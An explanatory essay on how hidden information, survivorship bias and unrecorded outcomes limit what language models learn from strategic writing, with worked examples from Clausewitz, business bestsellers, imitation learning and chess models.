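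A strategic archive may contain many clues that are effects of a decision rather than reasons for it, as a brake light is an effect of braking. Suppose that companies usually hire an investment bank once they have more or less decided to buy a rival. A model trained on their board papers could learn to recommend the purchase whenever the papers mention a bank. Its recommendations would match what boards usually do, but they would be useless to a board that had hired the bank to find out whether it should buy. *CIVIL* (2025) gives a simpler example, in which the misleading clue is a nearby object rather than an effect of the action. If the cup always stands next to a bowl while a person teaches a robot to make coffee, the robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl.

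To resolve the confusion, De Haan and colleagues train one model that can act on any subset of the available clues. They then find out which subset works, either by asking the expert what to do in situations where the subsets disagree or by trying the different versions and comparing their scores. Both methods require information beyond the recordings. De Haan and colleagues report that their approach resolved the confusion with far fewer questions to the expert than the standard method of repeatedly asking for corrections.

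Other researchers have tried to solve the problem with recordings alone. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses imitators that repeat the expert's previous action, but its method requires knowing in advance that the previous action is the misleading clue. Nobody has a list of the misleading clues in boardroom papers or military orders. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), each form of the problem has so far needed its own fix or an expert on call, and none of the specific fixes has been shown to work on another form. These results come from cars, robots and games, so it is still unclear how often language models make the same mistake with strategic documents.

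### When a model takes its own choice as evidence

Hidden information causes another problem once the model starts to act, because its own choices become part of the text it uses to predict what comes next. Ortega and colleagues explain this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from recordings of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The model works perfectly as a predictor. When the expert reaches for box 1, it correctly infers that the prize is there.

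Now the model has to choose a box. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks box 1 at random. In all the recordings, whoever chose box 1 found the prize there, so the model now assigns probability 1 to winning, when its real chance is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a delusion.

The same thing happens on the road with the ambush. When the general orders an attack, a reader can infer that the road is clear:

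$$p(\text{clear} \mid \text{attack}) = \frac{p(\text{attack} \mid \text{clear})\, p(\text{clear})}{p(\text{attack})} = \frac{1 \times 0.7}{0.7} = 1$$

If the model itself chose to attack without knowing about the ambush, its choice is no evidence at all, and the right figure is

$$p(\text{clear} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{attack})) = p(\text{clear}) = 0.7$$

where "do" marks an action that someone took without access to the hidden facts. A model that ignores the difference will write "attack" on what amounts to a weighted coin toss, and then plan the rest of the campaign as if scouts had cleared the road. In the texts it learned from, plans that began that way usually came from people who had reason to be confident.

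The delusion can persist even when outcomes contradict it. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one of which paid out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The imitator had a model of an expert who knew the best machine and chose it 60 percent of the time. In two of three runs of 20 rounds, an imitator that counted its own choices as evidence of which machine was best ended up mostly choosing a wrong one. When it counted only the payouts, it ended up mostly choosing the best machine in all three runs.

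Swamy and colleagues ran a similar experiment for 2,000 rounds, in which the learner got noisy signals about whether each choice had been correct. In the bad cases, an imitator trained only on recordings picked one of five options at random and then stuck with it, so it was right only a fifth of the time. Small changes in how noisy the signals were, or in how often the expert made mistakes, could determine whether it matched the expert or failed completely, which makes the failure hard to predict. Imitators that learned through interaction matched the expert whenever the signals carried any information.

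It is less clear how far this applies to today's chatbots. Ortega and colleagues argue that it applies to language models in principle, because a chatbot's input includes its own earlier sentences as well as the user's, but their example is an imagined conversation with a fast-food ordering system. They also expect the effect to be small when the input contains a lot of information about the hidden facts. A long, detailed briefing should therefore help, though briefings on strategy often leave out what matters most. Deployed models have also been trained on results, which may have made them rely less on their own earlier statements.

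### Archives that supply the missing facts

Information missing from a decision-maker's account sometimes becomes public later. Until the 1970s, Britain kept secret how extensively its codebreakers had read German radio messages during the Second World War, so Allied commanders who published memoirs in the 1940s and 1950s could not mention what had sometimes been their best information about the enemy. Someone who learned generalship from these books might have attributed to intuition what a commander knew from a decoded message. Historians can now compare the messages with the decisions, and in principle a model could too.

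If an archive includes the scouts' report with each of the general's orders, the imitator no longer has to average over cases with and without an ambush. It learns to attack when the scouts report a clear road, and can match the general's +7. But this only works if it also gets a scouts' report when someone asks it for advice. A model can learn what commanders paid attention to from an archive opened after thirty years, but that archive won't contain the enemy's current position.

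Research on robots and language models supports this distinction. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews methods in which a teacher has information that the student will later lack. It cites a self-driving system in which the teacher saw the exact layout of the scene and the student had only a camera. This worked because the student could recover the layout from the camera image. Weihs and colleagues show that imitation produces provably poor results when the student cannot recover the teacher's information.

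Robert and Qader's review covers language models that learn mathematics from a teacher model. The teacher is given the solution to each problem, and the student model learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each word without being given the solution. Kaur and colleagues found that this training could reduce accuracy by up to 17 percent in models that reason at length. Because the teacher has the solution, it gives little probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe", so the student stops writing them even though it still needs to reconsider.

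Much strategic writing may teach the same bad habit, because people who write plans and orders have often already decided based on facts they leave out. A model could copy their decisiveness without having their reasons. What the teacher saw made a large difference in a comparison by Yu and colleagues, where students scored 59.5 on a set of exam questions when their teacher had seen the final answer, 63.0 when it had seen nothing extra, and 71.3 when it had seen hints about the steps. If this carries over to strategy, which nobody seems to have tested, papers that show how a staff worked towards a decision would be better training material than the final order.

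### Asking before acting

A model can query a source of information instead of guessing. Suppose a scout reports correctly 90 percent of the time, whether or not there is an ambush. Attacking only when the scout reports a clear road yields an average of 0.63 × 10 − 0.03 × 40 = 5.1, which is less than the general's 7 but far better than retreating every time. It also avoids the delusion, because the scout's report comes from outside the model and is therefore evidence about the ambush.

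Imitation may not teach a model to ask questions often enough, though. The general's orders contain no questions because the general already knew about the ambush. A model can learn what people in a given position usually want to know from other texts, such as staff correspondence, interview transcripts and the lists of questions that consultants send to new clients. But it would learn to ask only as often as those people did, and they generally knew more about their situation than the model does. The user can partly make up for this by telling the model to list what it needs to know before recommending anything, although this won't help if the user doesn't know the answers either.

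### Learning through interaction

Ortega and colleagues show that a model can learn to stop treating its own choices as evidence if an expert who knows the hidden facts watches it act and says at each step what they would have done. Recordings cannot replace this expert. If the model retreats where the recorded general attacked, the recording does not show what would have happened next. Another recording that begins with a retreat doesn't solve the problem, because that general may have retreated from an ambush that was absent in the first case. Ortega and colleagues stress that more data would not help, even if it contained every possible sequence of events.

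But an expert's corrections do not make up for ignorance on the first move. The general would tell the model to attack in 70 percent of cases, and a model that attacked that often without knowing whether there was an ambush would still average −3.5. The corrections help when the same hidden situation lasts for many moves and each move reveals something about it, as with the slot machines.

By contrast, a model trained on results, which tries both actions many times and sees the payoffs, will learn that attacking averages −5 and retreating 0, so it will retreat. That is the best it can do without more information. To approach the general's +7, it must also be able to send out a scout and learn through practice that scouting is worthwhile.

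Swamy and colleagues' guarantees for learning through interaction also require that the learner can recover from its early mistakes. A company in a price war may be able to, since it can change its prices after seeing each week's sales, but a general whose corps has marched into an ambush usually cannot.

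## Which strategies get written about

A model can learn from a decision only if somebody wrote about it, and people write more about decisions that worked. Survivorship means that successful people and organisations are over-represented in the record because failures vanish or go undescribed. *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (2025) illustrates it with shipwrecked sailors who said that dolphins had saved them by nudging them towards an island. Marine biologists later found that dolphins nudge swimmers in all directions, but the sailors they nudged out to sea did not return to report it.

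Those sailors may all have been telling the truth, but a collection of honest, detailed accounts can still mislead if the outcome determined which ones were included.

### How failures drop out

Failed organisations are the first to disappear from the written record, because when a company closes, its staff scatter and nobody has much reason to keep its papers. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that media coverage follows corporate activity and investors' attention, so firms that fail or quietly leave the market get less coverage. A company that survives by dropping a bad strategy also has little reason to write about it.

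Failed leaders also drop out of the written record. Organisations promote managers who get good results and remove those who don't, so the people who give interviews and sign book contracts are mostly those who succeeded. A former head of a large company is much more likely to find a publisher than someone whose firm folded in its third year.

Authors then choose which of the remaining strategies to write about. Krakovsky (2004), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports that the organisational researcher Jerker Denrell asked some "best practices" experts whether they had looked at failures as well as successes. They said they hadn't, because they were interested in success. Academics have a milder version of this problem. They tend to study practices that have spread widely, because more data exist on them. *Selective Sampling of Empirical Settings in Organizational Studies*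 uses simulations to show that this leads them to underestimate how contagious practices are.

### Why risky strategies look good among survivors

*Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (Denrell, 2003) describes a bias in how managers learn from other organisations. Many organisations have failed and can no longer be observed, and books and the business press favour the most successful survivors. Denrell calls this the undersampling of failure.

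One result is that useless advice looks well supported. Denrell tells students that all successful executives brush their teeth, but so do unsuccessful ones. A less obvious case came up at a seminar, where the speaker said that people who had founded several companies were unusually persistent and could win support for projects that most people doubted. Denrell thought that someone would need the same qualities to fail spectacularly.

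Denrell's main result concerns risk. A risky practice, in this sense, is one that makes results more variable, and it need not improve them on average. Suppose that two groups of firms both average zero, but that results in the second group vary more, and that any firm whose result falls below $-c$ disappears. If results follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the survivors' average is

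$$E[X \mid X > -c] = \sigma\,\frac{\phi(c/\sigma)}{\Phi(c/\sigma)}$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and $\Phi$ is the share of the curve to the left of it. With $c = 10$, survivors average about 2.9 when $\sigma$ is 10 and about 18 when $\sigma$ is 30. The second group looks six times as good, although neither practice is better than the other. The difference comes from the firms that vanished, which were 16 percent of the first group and 37 percent of the second.

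Denrell argues that several familiar lessons could arise this way. A company's results vary more when it puts all its resources into one line of business instead of spreading them, or when it acts without much information. Both practices will tend to look superior when only surviving companies are examined. Popular authors have found many successful companies that concentrated on a single core product, but Denrell notes that Kodak and Xerox did too.

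A longer track record isn't necessarily better evidence of skill. *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* describes firms whose fortunes rise and fall entirely at random and that exit when they hit a lower limit. After a while the survivors become less and less likely to fail, because most of them have, by luck, risen well above the limit. An observer could easily attribute their falling failure rate to experience. In *When More Selection is Worse*, by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, firms do differ in skill, but the average skill of survivors can rise at first and later fall as selection continues.

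### Two thousand firms

An invented example shows how this could affect a model. Of 2,000 firms, half are cautious and gain 10 each. The other half are bold, each with an equal chance of gaining 40 or losing 30, for an average gain of 5. The firms that lose disappear, and authors write books about the remaining firms in proportion to their gains.

| | Cautious | Bold |
|---|---|---|
| Firms at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
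| Average result, all firms | +10 | +5 |
| Survivors | 1,000 | 500 |
| Average result, survivors | +10 | +40 |
| Share of survivors | 67 percent | 33 percent |
| Share of books | 33 percent | 67 percent |

The first stage of selection, the disappearance of failed firms, makes boldness look four times as profitable as caution, when it is really half as profitable. It also makes bold firms rarer, so a model that copied what surviving firms do would mostly recommend caution. But in the second stage, authors favor stories of large gains, so two thirds of the books praise boldness.

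A model that matched the books would recommend boldness two thirds of the time, and clients who followed its advice would average about 6.7. At a temperature near zero, it would recommend boldness every time, and they would average 5. Clients who chose by coin toss would average 7.5. The model could also support its advice with accurate figures, since every bold company in the books gained 40.

Deployed models seem to favour certain strategies regardless of the circumstances. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) gave leading models seven common business dilemmas. The models mostly recommended differentiation over competing as a commodity, augmenting workers over automating their jobs, and the long term over the short term. Changing the details of the company made little difference to these recommendations across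 thousands of simulations. Levina compares the models to new MBA graduates who repeat what is popular.

That is what we would expect from a model that had absorbed the balance of opinion in business writing. It is weaker evidence of survivorship, because fashion alone or later training that rewards agreeable answers could also produce it. The favoured options also aren't obviously the risky ones. Kong and colleagues cite somewhat more relevant experiments, in which language models favoured large companies' shares when the evidence conflicted and were more confident about larger firms. Large firms are disproportionately survivors, but they are also the firms with the most text about them, and these experiments can't separate the two explanations.

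### What became of the praised companies

Three bestsellers, *In Search of Excellence* (1982), *Built to Last* (1994) and *Good to Great* (2001), picked out 50 outstanding companies between them and looked for what those companies had in common. If the practices in these books caused the success, the companies should have kept doing well.

Liu (2020), in *Huge success in business is largely based on luck*, reports that 16 of the 50 companies failed within five years of the books' publication and another 23 did worse than the S&P 500. Only five stayed about as good as they were when the books featured them.

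McKinsey's *What happened to the world’s “greatest” companies?* gives a more favourable count, though McKinsey is hardly neutral, since the research for *In Search of Excellence* began there. It found that an investor who bought all the companies and held them for 15 to 20 years would have beaten the index by 1.7 percent, apparently per year. But four very successful investments, including Wal-Mart and Intel, produced almost all of that margin. The odds of any one company beating the market were 52 to 48, and there were 16 big losers and 8 big winners.

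The two counts conflict on how many companies failed. McKinsey lists three bankruptcies and six takeovers over the whole period, and two of the companies taken over were doing well. So Liu must mean something broader by failure than going out of business. Both counts show that the typical praised company went on to do about as well as the market or worse, which matters more here than the number of failures.

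This is weaker evidence against the advice than it looks, because it mostly concerns share prices. If investors already knew a company was excellent, its shares were expensive, so it could stay excellent while its shareholders earned ordinary returns. The finance and operations professors Resnick and Smunt make this point about *Good to Great* in a passage quoted by the CFA Institute. None of the book's 11 companies was by then earning returns significantly above what its risk would justify, and the professors suggest the market had already priced in whatever ability the managers had. But Antunovich, Laster and Mitnick, in *Are High-Quality Firms Also High-Quality Investments?*, found that well-regarded firms earned above-average returns for up to five years.

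Jim Collins writes in *How Companies Go from Good to Great to Irrelevant* that his study for *Good to Great* also included six companies that rose and then fell back, such as Rubbermaid. This is better than studying successes alone, but the companies still entered the study because of results that Collins already knew. Wake Forest University's *Babcock professors scrutinize methodology in best-selling business book* adds two of Resnick and Smunt's objections, that choosing the starting month for each company's transformation amounted to data mining and that Collins never tested whether greatness lasted in later periods.

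A model trained on these books has probably also been trained on accounts of Kodak's bankruptcy, so it is unlikely to recommend Kodak as an example today. The general advice is harder to correct, because it is now repeated without naming the companies it was based on, and news of the bankruptcy doesn't usually mention that Kodak was once part of the evidence for a management theory.

### Which battles and wars get coverage

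Winners have an advantage in military writing as well. *Converging “Truths”?* compares Wikipedia articles about battles fought more than 175 years ago. Early articles in the winners' languages tended to be older, longer and more heavily revised. They were also closer in meaning to the average of all the language editions, which suggests that the winners' version was the standard one. These gaps shrank over time.

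However, winning doesn't always lead to flattering descriptions. *Framing War Across Languages* (Xia and Gomez-Zara, 2026) analysed articles in 20 languages on 2,542 battles since 1900. Some language editions portrayed their own side as more powerful than the enemy, and others as less powerful. Accounts from language communities that took no part in a war were much like one another. A model trained on many languages can therefore learn a fairly stable description of most battles that people have written about.

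Often nobody wrote about the strategies people used. *Analysing Timelines of National Histories across Wikipedia Editions* (2017) found that between 60 and 80 percent of the dates in national history articles in 30 language editions fell after 1800, with peaks at the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) uses a dataset of 565 conflicts since the year 1, which lacks much of the fighting in the Americas and Australia before Europeans arrived.

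Whether the gaps matter depends on the question. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) argues that historians are more likely to report large wars, and finds that deleting 30 percent of the recorded wars at random barely changes estimates of how deadly the worst ones get. But strategists often want to know things like how leaders kept a small war small, and the cases that would show this are the ones most likely to be missing.

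### Records of failure

Strategic writing does include failures, and some leave an enormous record. Defeated armies write a great deal, as German generals did for the Americans after the Second World War. Governments hold inquiries into disasters, and courts publish evidence that companies would never have released. After Enron collapsed in 2001, investigators made public about half a million of its employees' emails. Few thriving companies have exposed as much of their internal discussions.

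This reply is strongest for major wars and for disasters that killed many people or cost investors a fortune, and much weaker for ordinary business failures. Most small firms close without a court case, and plans that a board quietly abandons leave even fewer records. Coverage is selective even when the subject is failure. *Dynamics and Biases of Online Attention* (2016) found that English Wikipedia paid more attention to air crashes involving North American and European airlines, while Spanish Wikipedia favoured Latin American ones. Jaime Roldós, the president of Ecuador, died in a crash in 1981. Several editions had a biography of him, but no edition had an article on the flight.

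Inquiries also introduce the opposite bias. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, investigators collected the warnings that officers had missed, but nobody held an inquiry into similar warnings that came to nothing. Readers of such reports will tend to conclude that planners should act on every warning, just as readers of business bestsellers will tend to favor boldness. Training on both kinds of text won't necessarily cancel the errors, because they may differ in size or concern different decisions.

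The halo effect makes this worse, because writers call a bold strategy "vision" if it succeeded and "recklessness" if it failed. A text predictor could be trained on a thousand cases of each without learning that the strategies were similar.

### Why more text of the same kind doesn't help

In early 2021, a survey of Facebook users collected about 250,000 responses a week on whether Americans had had a COVID-19 vaccination. By May it overestimated the true figure by 17 percentage points, while a carefully sampled panel of about 1,000 people came much closer. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, calculate that in April the large survey was no more accurate than a random sample of ten people would have been. They split the error of any such average into three factors:

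$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma$$

Here $N$ is the number of cases in the world, $n$ is the number in the record, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the cases' values, and $\rho$ is the correlation between a case's value and whether it gets into the record. In a random sample $\rho$ is close to zero. Among the invented bold firms it is 1, because success alone decided which of them survived. The record includes 500 of the 1,000 bold firms, and the standard deviation across all 1,000 is 35. The error is therefore 1 × 1 × 35 = 35, which is the gap between the recorded average of 40 and the true average of 5.

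More text reduces this error only if it adds missing cases. A second book about the same survivors does not increase $n$. Even new cases reduce the error only slowly if authors keep choosing them in the same way.

Experiments with models that describe images support the same conclusion. People rarely mention in a caption what is absent from a picture or what happened just before it. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) found that more data, larger models and captions translated from other languages did little or nothing to improve one family of models' answers to questions about such things. Asking caption writers to include this information did far more. When asked to mention what was absent, writers did so in 52 captions in 100, compared with 2 in 100 under ordinary instructions.

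Bigger models can overcome some gaps of this kind. People seldom write down an object's usual colour because everybody knows it, yet *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022) found that large language models did almost twice as well as small ones at naming it, and that they did not just follow word frequencies. But a banana's usual colour can be worked out from many indirect clues, whereas the number of bold firms that failed may have left none. A model that has read Denrell can usefully warn a user that failures are missing, but the warning doesn't show whether to lower the estimate for boldness from 40 to 30 or to 5.

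### What would correct it

A few recorded failures can be enough to correct the average if we know how likely each kind of case was to be recorded. Suppose all 500 bold winners are written about but only 10 of the 500 bold losers are. The plain average of these 510 results is 38.6, hardly better than before. If we count each recorded loser fifty times, the average is 5, which is correct. This only works if every kind of case has some chance of being recorded, because weighting can't account for a kind of failure that nobody described. For most strategic writing, the sampling rates are also unknown, and a model's training text doesn't include them.

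The other remedy is a complete list of cases, drawn up before anyone knows the results. Researchers who study investment funds have come close to this. *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices* (2026) summarises two studies which found that leaving out closed funds had overstated average returns by 1 to 2 percent a year. Measuring this required records of the closed funds.

Kong and colleagues want tests of financial language models to cover every firm that existed at the time, including those that later left the market. Of the 164 papers they reviewed, only about two mentioned survivorship. *How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?* (Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed, 2012) uses data on American companies from 1965 to 2008 to work out how long a firm must perform well before luck becomes an unlikely explanation.

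Similar lists are possible for some strategic decisions. For example, public companies announce most large acquisitions when they agree to them, so someone could follow every deal announced in a given year and commission an account of each, including the dull ones. It would be much harder to list the acquisitions that boards considered and rejected, or the attacks that generals decided not to make.

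## Decisions recorded without their results

A model trained on the board papers behind every acquisition announced in a given year, including the dull and disastrous ones, could still fail to learn which purchases were wise. The results would mostly be in other documents, written years later. Nobody would know what would have happened if a board had rejected its deal. The result of any one deal would also depend partly on luck, so it would be weak evidence about the judgment behind it.

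### Results that appear later and elsewhere

A board paper on a proposed purchase usually ends with a recommendation. Accounts published three or five years later may show whether the purchase paid off, but they mix its effects with those of everything else the company did. Since the training loss depends only on the words in the board paper, a model learns much the same thing from a successful purchase and a ruinous one if their papers were similar.

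Even a reader who has records of both a decision and its result may struggle to connect them. In a chapter of *On War* about how critics should judge past campaigns, the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz says that cause and effect are easy to connect when they are close together. If an army is taken by surprise, for example, nobody doubts why it fought badly. But a lost battle explains only part of how a war ended, and the more distant the result, the more other causes a critic has to allow for. Clausewitz accepts that some of these causes can never be recovered. He thinks the real harm comes when critics insist that the known facts explain the result completely. A language model asked why a campaign failed can easily make the same mistake, since most of the explanations it has learned from sound complete.

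### The option that nobody tried

In July 1796 Napoleon Bonaparte was besieging Mantua, in northern Italy, when an Austrian army of 50,000 men approached in separate columns to relieve the town. Bonaparte gave up the siege, marched out with his whole force and beat the columns one after another. But he lost his siege guns and could not replace them during that campaign, and Mantua, which would otherwise have fallen very soon, held out for another six months. Clausewitz writes that he had heard only admiration for the victories.

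Clausewitz says that critics who praise or blame a commander should try to collect everything he knew and all his motives, and leave out what he could not have known and, "above all, the result". He adds that nobody can fully do this, because some of what the commander knew is lost and critics can't completely forget how things turned out.

Clausewitz's own criticism of Bonaparte comes fairly close to this standard, because it relies mainly on facts available in July 1796. Bonaparte could foresee that he would lose the guns. He could instead have stayed where he was and defended the siege from behind fortifications facing outwards, as French armies had often done successfully under Louis XIV. Clausewitz thought 40,000 of the best infantry in the world would have had little to fear behind such lines. But a century later the method was so far out of fashion that nobody proposed it. Clausewitz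 found no sign in Bonaparte's memoirs or anywhere else that Bonaparte had considered it, and no earlier critic had mentioned it.

Clausewitz's rule is that critics cannot fairly censure a decision until someone points out a better one, and nothing written about the campaign mentioned the better option at Mantua. A model trained on those writings would have learned to praise the victories. It might also have learned about Louis XIV's sieges from other books, as Clausewitz did. But mentioning them would not have helped it predict what admirers of the campaign wrote, so training would not have taught it to make the connection.

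The proposed alternative also has no result, because Bonaparte never tried it. If $Y_a$ is the result of the option a leader chose and $Y_b$ is what the best alternative would have produced, the quality of the choice depends on

$$Y_a - Y_b$$

and history supplies only $Y_a$. A product launch that earns 20 million dollars will look like a success even if waiting a year would have earned 50 million. A chess player can go back to the position and let a computer play out the rejected move. A historian can only look for other commanders who chose differently in similar circumstances, and they may have chosen differently because the circumstances weren't so similar.

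### How many decisions it takes to recognise skill

Bonaparte's invasion of Russia in 1812 depended on whether the capture of Moscow would frighten Tsar Alexander into making peace. Clausewitz points out that Bonaparte had taken much the same gamble in 1805, 1807 and 1809, and each time the defeated ruler had given in, but Alexander did not. Clausewitz argues that it would be arbitrary to conclude from this that the earlier campaigns had also been imprudent, because no one can trace all the causes of a defeated ruler's decision. On that point alone, he judges by the results and concludes that Bonaparte was right about his opponents three times and wrong once.

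Three successes in four is very little evidence of skill. Suppose that a good decision-maker succeeds in 55 percent of such gambles and a mediocre one in 50 percent. The chance of exactly three successes is 4 × 0.55³ × 0.45, or about 30 percent, for the good decision-maker and 25 percent for the mediocre one. Someone who first thought Bonaparte equally likely to be either would now put the chance that he was the good one at about 55 percent.

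To tell the two apart reliably, we might accept a 5 percent risk of mistaking a mediocre decision-maker for a good one, and want an 80 percent chance of recognising a good one. The number of comparable decisions required is then

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.842\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}}{0.55 - 0.50}\right)^2 \approx 616$$

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to the 5 and the 80 percent, and the square roots measure how much a single result varies. A leader who took one such decision every month would need more than 50 years. With 20 decisions each, the mediocre decision-maker would have more successes than the good one nearly a third of the time.

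Larger differences take far fewer decisions to detect. About 37 are enough to tell someone who succeeds 70 percent of the time from someone who succeeds 50 percent of the time. But an advantage that large may be rare, because leaders face opponents who are also trying to win, and even 37 decisions as important as marching on Moscow would be a lot for one leader.

Chess researchers face the same problem with far more data. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) measured the strength of chess-playing models in Elo points, the usual rating scale, on which a player who scores 55 percent against an opponent is about 35 points stronger. After 200 games, which is more than the number of campaigns any general has fought, a model's rating was still uncertain by about 50 points in either direction. After 1,000 games, it was uncertain by about 30.

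A model could instead pool thousands of decisions by different leaders and learn whether a certain kind of move, such as a surprise attack or a price cut, tends to work. Luck would then largely average out. This is probably the best hope for learning from recorded results, but it only works if the record includes the failures and the cases are really comparable. A commander deciding whether to march on Moscow could learn little from the thousands of recorded attacks. Clausewitz compares that gamble with only three others, all of them Napoleon's.

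### Asking for a plan that succeeded

Users can try to get better advice from a model by telling it that the plan it is about to write succeeded, or that the plan's author is a great strategist. This is called conditioning, which means steering a model by stating in its input a property the text should have. The idea is appealing because a text predictor has learned to reproduce both good and bad decisions, and the right description might select the good ones.

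Researchers have studied a simple version of this, called return-conditioned imitation, in games and simulated robots. They label each recorded action with its return, the total reward the player went on to collect. The model learns to predict the action from the situation and the return. After training, the user enters a high return, and the model does what players who achieved that return usually did.

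Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write the policy that a perfect learner would end up with as

$$p(a \mid s, g) = p(a \mid s)\,\frac{p(g \mid s, a)}{p(g \mid s)}$$

where $s$ is the situation, $a$ the action and $g$ the requested return. The model starts from how often people chose an action and adjusts this according to how often the requested return followed. As *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts it, the weighting favours the actions that led to the target over those that did not. If an action always has the same result, this is just what the user wants.

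Imitation can go badly wrong when chance is involved. In an invented example, a safe move always yields 10, while a gamble yields 100 one time in twenty and otherwise nothing, for an average of 5. Half of the recorded leaders chose the safe move and half gambled.

| What the user asks for | How often the model gambles | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 50 percent | 7.5 |
| A result of 100 | Always | 5 |
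| A result of 10 | Never | 10 |
| Any result above 0 | About 5 percent | 9.8 |

Only gamblers ever got 100, so a model conditioned on 100 will always gamble. This would be true even if only one leader in a thousand had gambled. Asking for a winning order failed in the earlier ambush example because the general had information that the model lacked, but here nobody has hidden information and the failure comes from luck alone.

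Asking for a modest result works well in this example, but a user who knows to ask for exactly 10 has already worked out what the best reliable option yields. People who want strategic advice are more likely to ask for a big success.

Sometimes a model won't make the best decision no matter what it is asked for. To put numbers on an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, suppose a good move works 90 percent of the time, but only 10 percent of people choose it. Everyone else chooses a bad move that works 10 percent of the time. Successes are then split evenly between the two moves, because each accounts for a success in 9 percent of all cases. A model told to succeed will therefore choose each move half the time and succeed in 50 percent of cases, compared with 18 percent for plain imitation and 90 percent for always choosing the good move.

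Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested return-conditioned imitation on games of chance. One was a simplified version of 2048, a puzzle in which players merge numbered tiles as new ones appear at random. The model won this game only about 60 percent of the time when told to win. Training it on the full collection of five million steps of play, rather than 5 percent of it, made no difference. The model copied everything winners had done, including poor moves that had worked only by luck.

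Their remedy is to condition on average results instead of actual ones. They first sort the recorded games into groups so that knowing a game's group does not help predict its chance events. They then label each game with its group's average return and train on those labels. In the invented example, every safe move would be labeled 10 and every gamble 5, including the gambles that returned 100. A model asked for the best available label would then play safe. This method won about 80 percent of its games of 2048.

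This approach would be hard to apply to strategic writing. Paster and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail when a model cannot learn reasonably well how the world responds to actions. The method also needs enough similar cases to estimate an average. For gambles like the march on Moscow, the average would come from four results, including Moscow itself.

Long sequences of decisions are a further problem, even when chance plays no part. A return scores a whole game, so if a brilliant opening is followed by one terrible blunder, the opening moves get a low label too. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that return-conditioned imitation cannot in general combine the good parts of different attempts. In one of their examples, the amount of data needed grows tenfold for every two extra steps. The same problem could easily arise with wars, since a model told to write like the winners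 would learn little from a well-planned campaign by the losing side.

### Asking for a strong player

Chess is a good place to test whether stating the author's skill helps, because players have ratings based on many games. *ChessGPT* (2023) reported the first results, which were discouraging. Its language model, trained on chess games and writing about chess, played about equally well whatever rating the prompt gave. The model may have learned one average way of playing for all ratings.

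A predictor can still learn a lot about skill. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a model only to predict the next character in records of chess games. The model learned to estimate the players' strength because doing so improved its predictions. Karvonen found a pattern in the model's internal activity that represented skill, and adding it made the model win up to 2.6 times as often. So an imitator may be able to play better than it normally does, and the right steering can bring out that ability.

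Later models also respond to stated ratings. In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) added written instructions to a strong chess program and found that its predicted moves changed smoothly as the stated rating rose. But when the stated rating was far below those in its training data, the program partly went back to playing well. They measured how closely the model matched human moves, not whether it won games.

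Allie, the chess model in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), did play against people. Its developers trained it on 91 million human games marked with the players' ratings. When they set its rating to 2500, about grandmaster level, it performed at about 2260 against opponents rated 2500. A version that also looked ahead at possible continuations reached 2528. The rating setting made Allie choose moves like a strong player's, but it could not replace the calculation strong players do before they move.

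Badanin's chess model, which takes requests in ordinary language, followed requests about style well. When told to castle queenside, it did so about 97 percent of the times it castled. But requests to play well or badly, even "play badly on purpose", made no measurable difference to its strength. Badanin attributes this to the training data, in which all the games with descriptions came from strong players, so the model had never seen a description paired with weak play. Its strength fell only when the prompt named particular bad habits. Telling it to move instantly and ignore every threat reduced its rating from 1794 to 1605.

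Strategic writing may have a similar defect. Asking a model to write as a great strategist can only work if it has learned how great strategists' decisions differ from ordinary ones, but published authors are mostly people whom someone considered successful. The label "great strategist" is also much less reliable than a chess rating, because writers usually base it on a few famous results, which the calculation above suggests are weak evidence. The model could still learn to associate the label with a confident tone and references to Clausewitz.

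### Asking for an expert

Many users begin a prompt by telling a chatbot that it is an expert. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) tested this with 38 expert roles and 1,140 questions in six fields. Overall, the roles changed the character of the answers considerably but made little difference to their quality. The roles helped most with advice, as in medicine and psychology, so strategic advice might benefit too. But language models judged the answers, and nobody acted on them. An answer that reads more like an expert's could score higher without being better advice.

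Games avoid this difficulty because they record what the model does. *LUDOBENCH* (2026) gave models decisions from the board game Ludo and told them to play in styles such as aggressive or cautious. The instructions had weak and unreliable effects. When one model, Haiku, could choose between capturing an opposing piece and making a safe move, it captured 66 percent of the time without the instruction to play safely and 88 percent of the time with it. A greedy persona had the most effect, perhaps because its instructions included a concrete goal, to advance towards home. This fits Badanin's finding that the chess model responded to specific habits and ignored general requests about quality.

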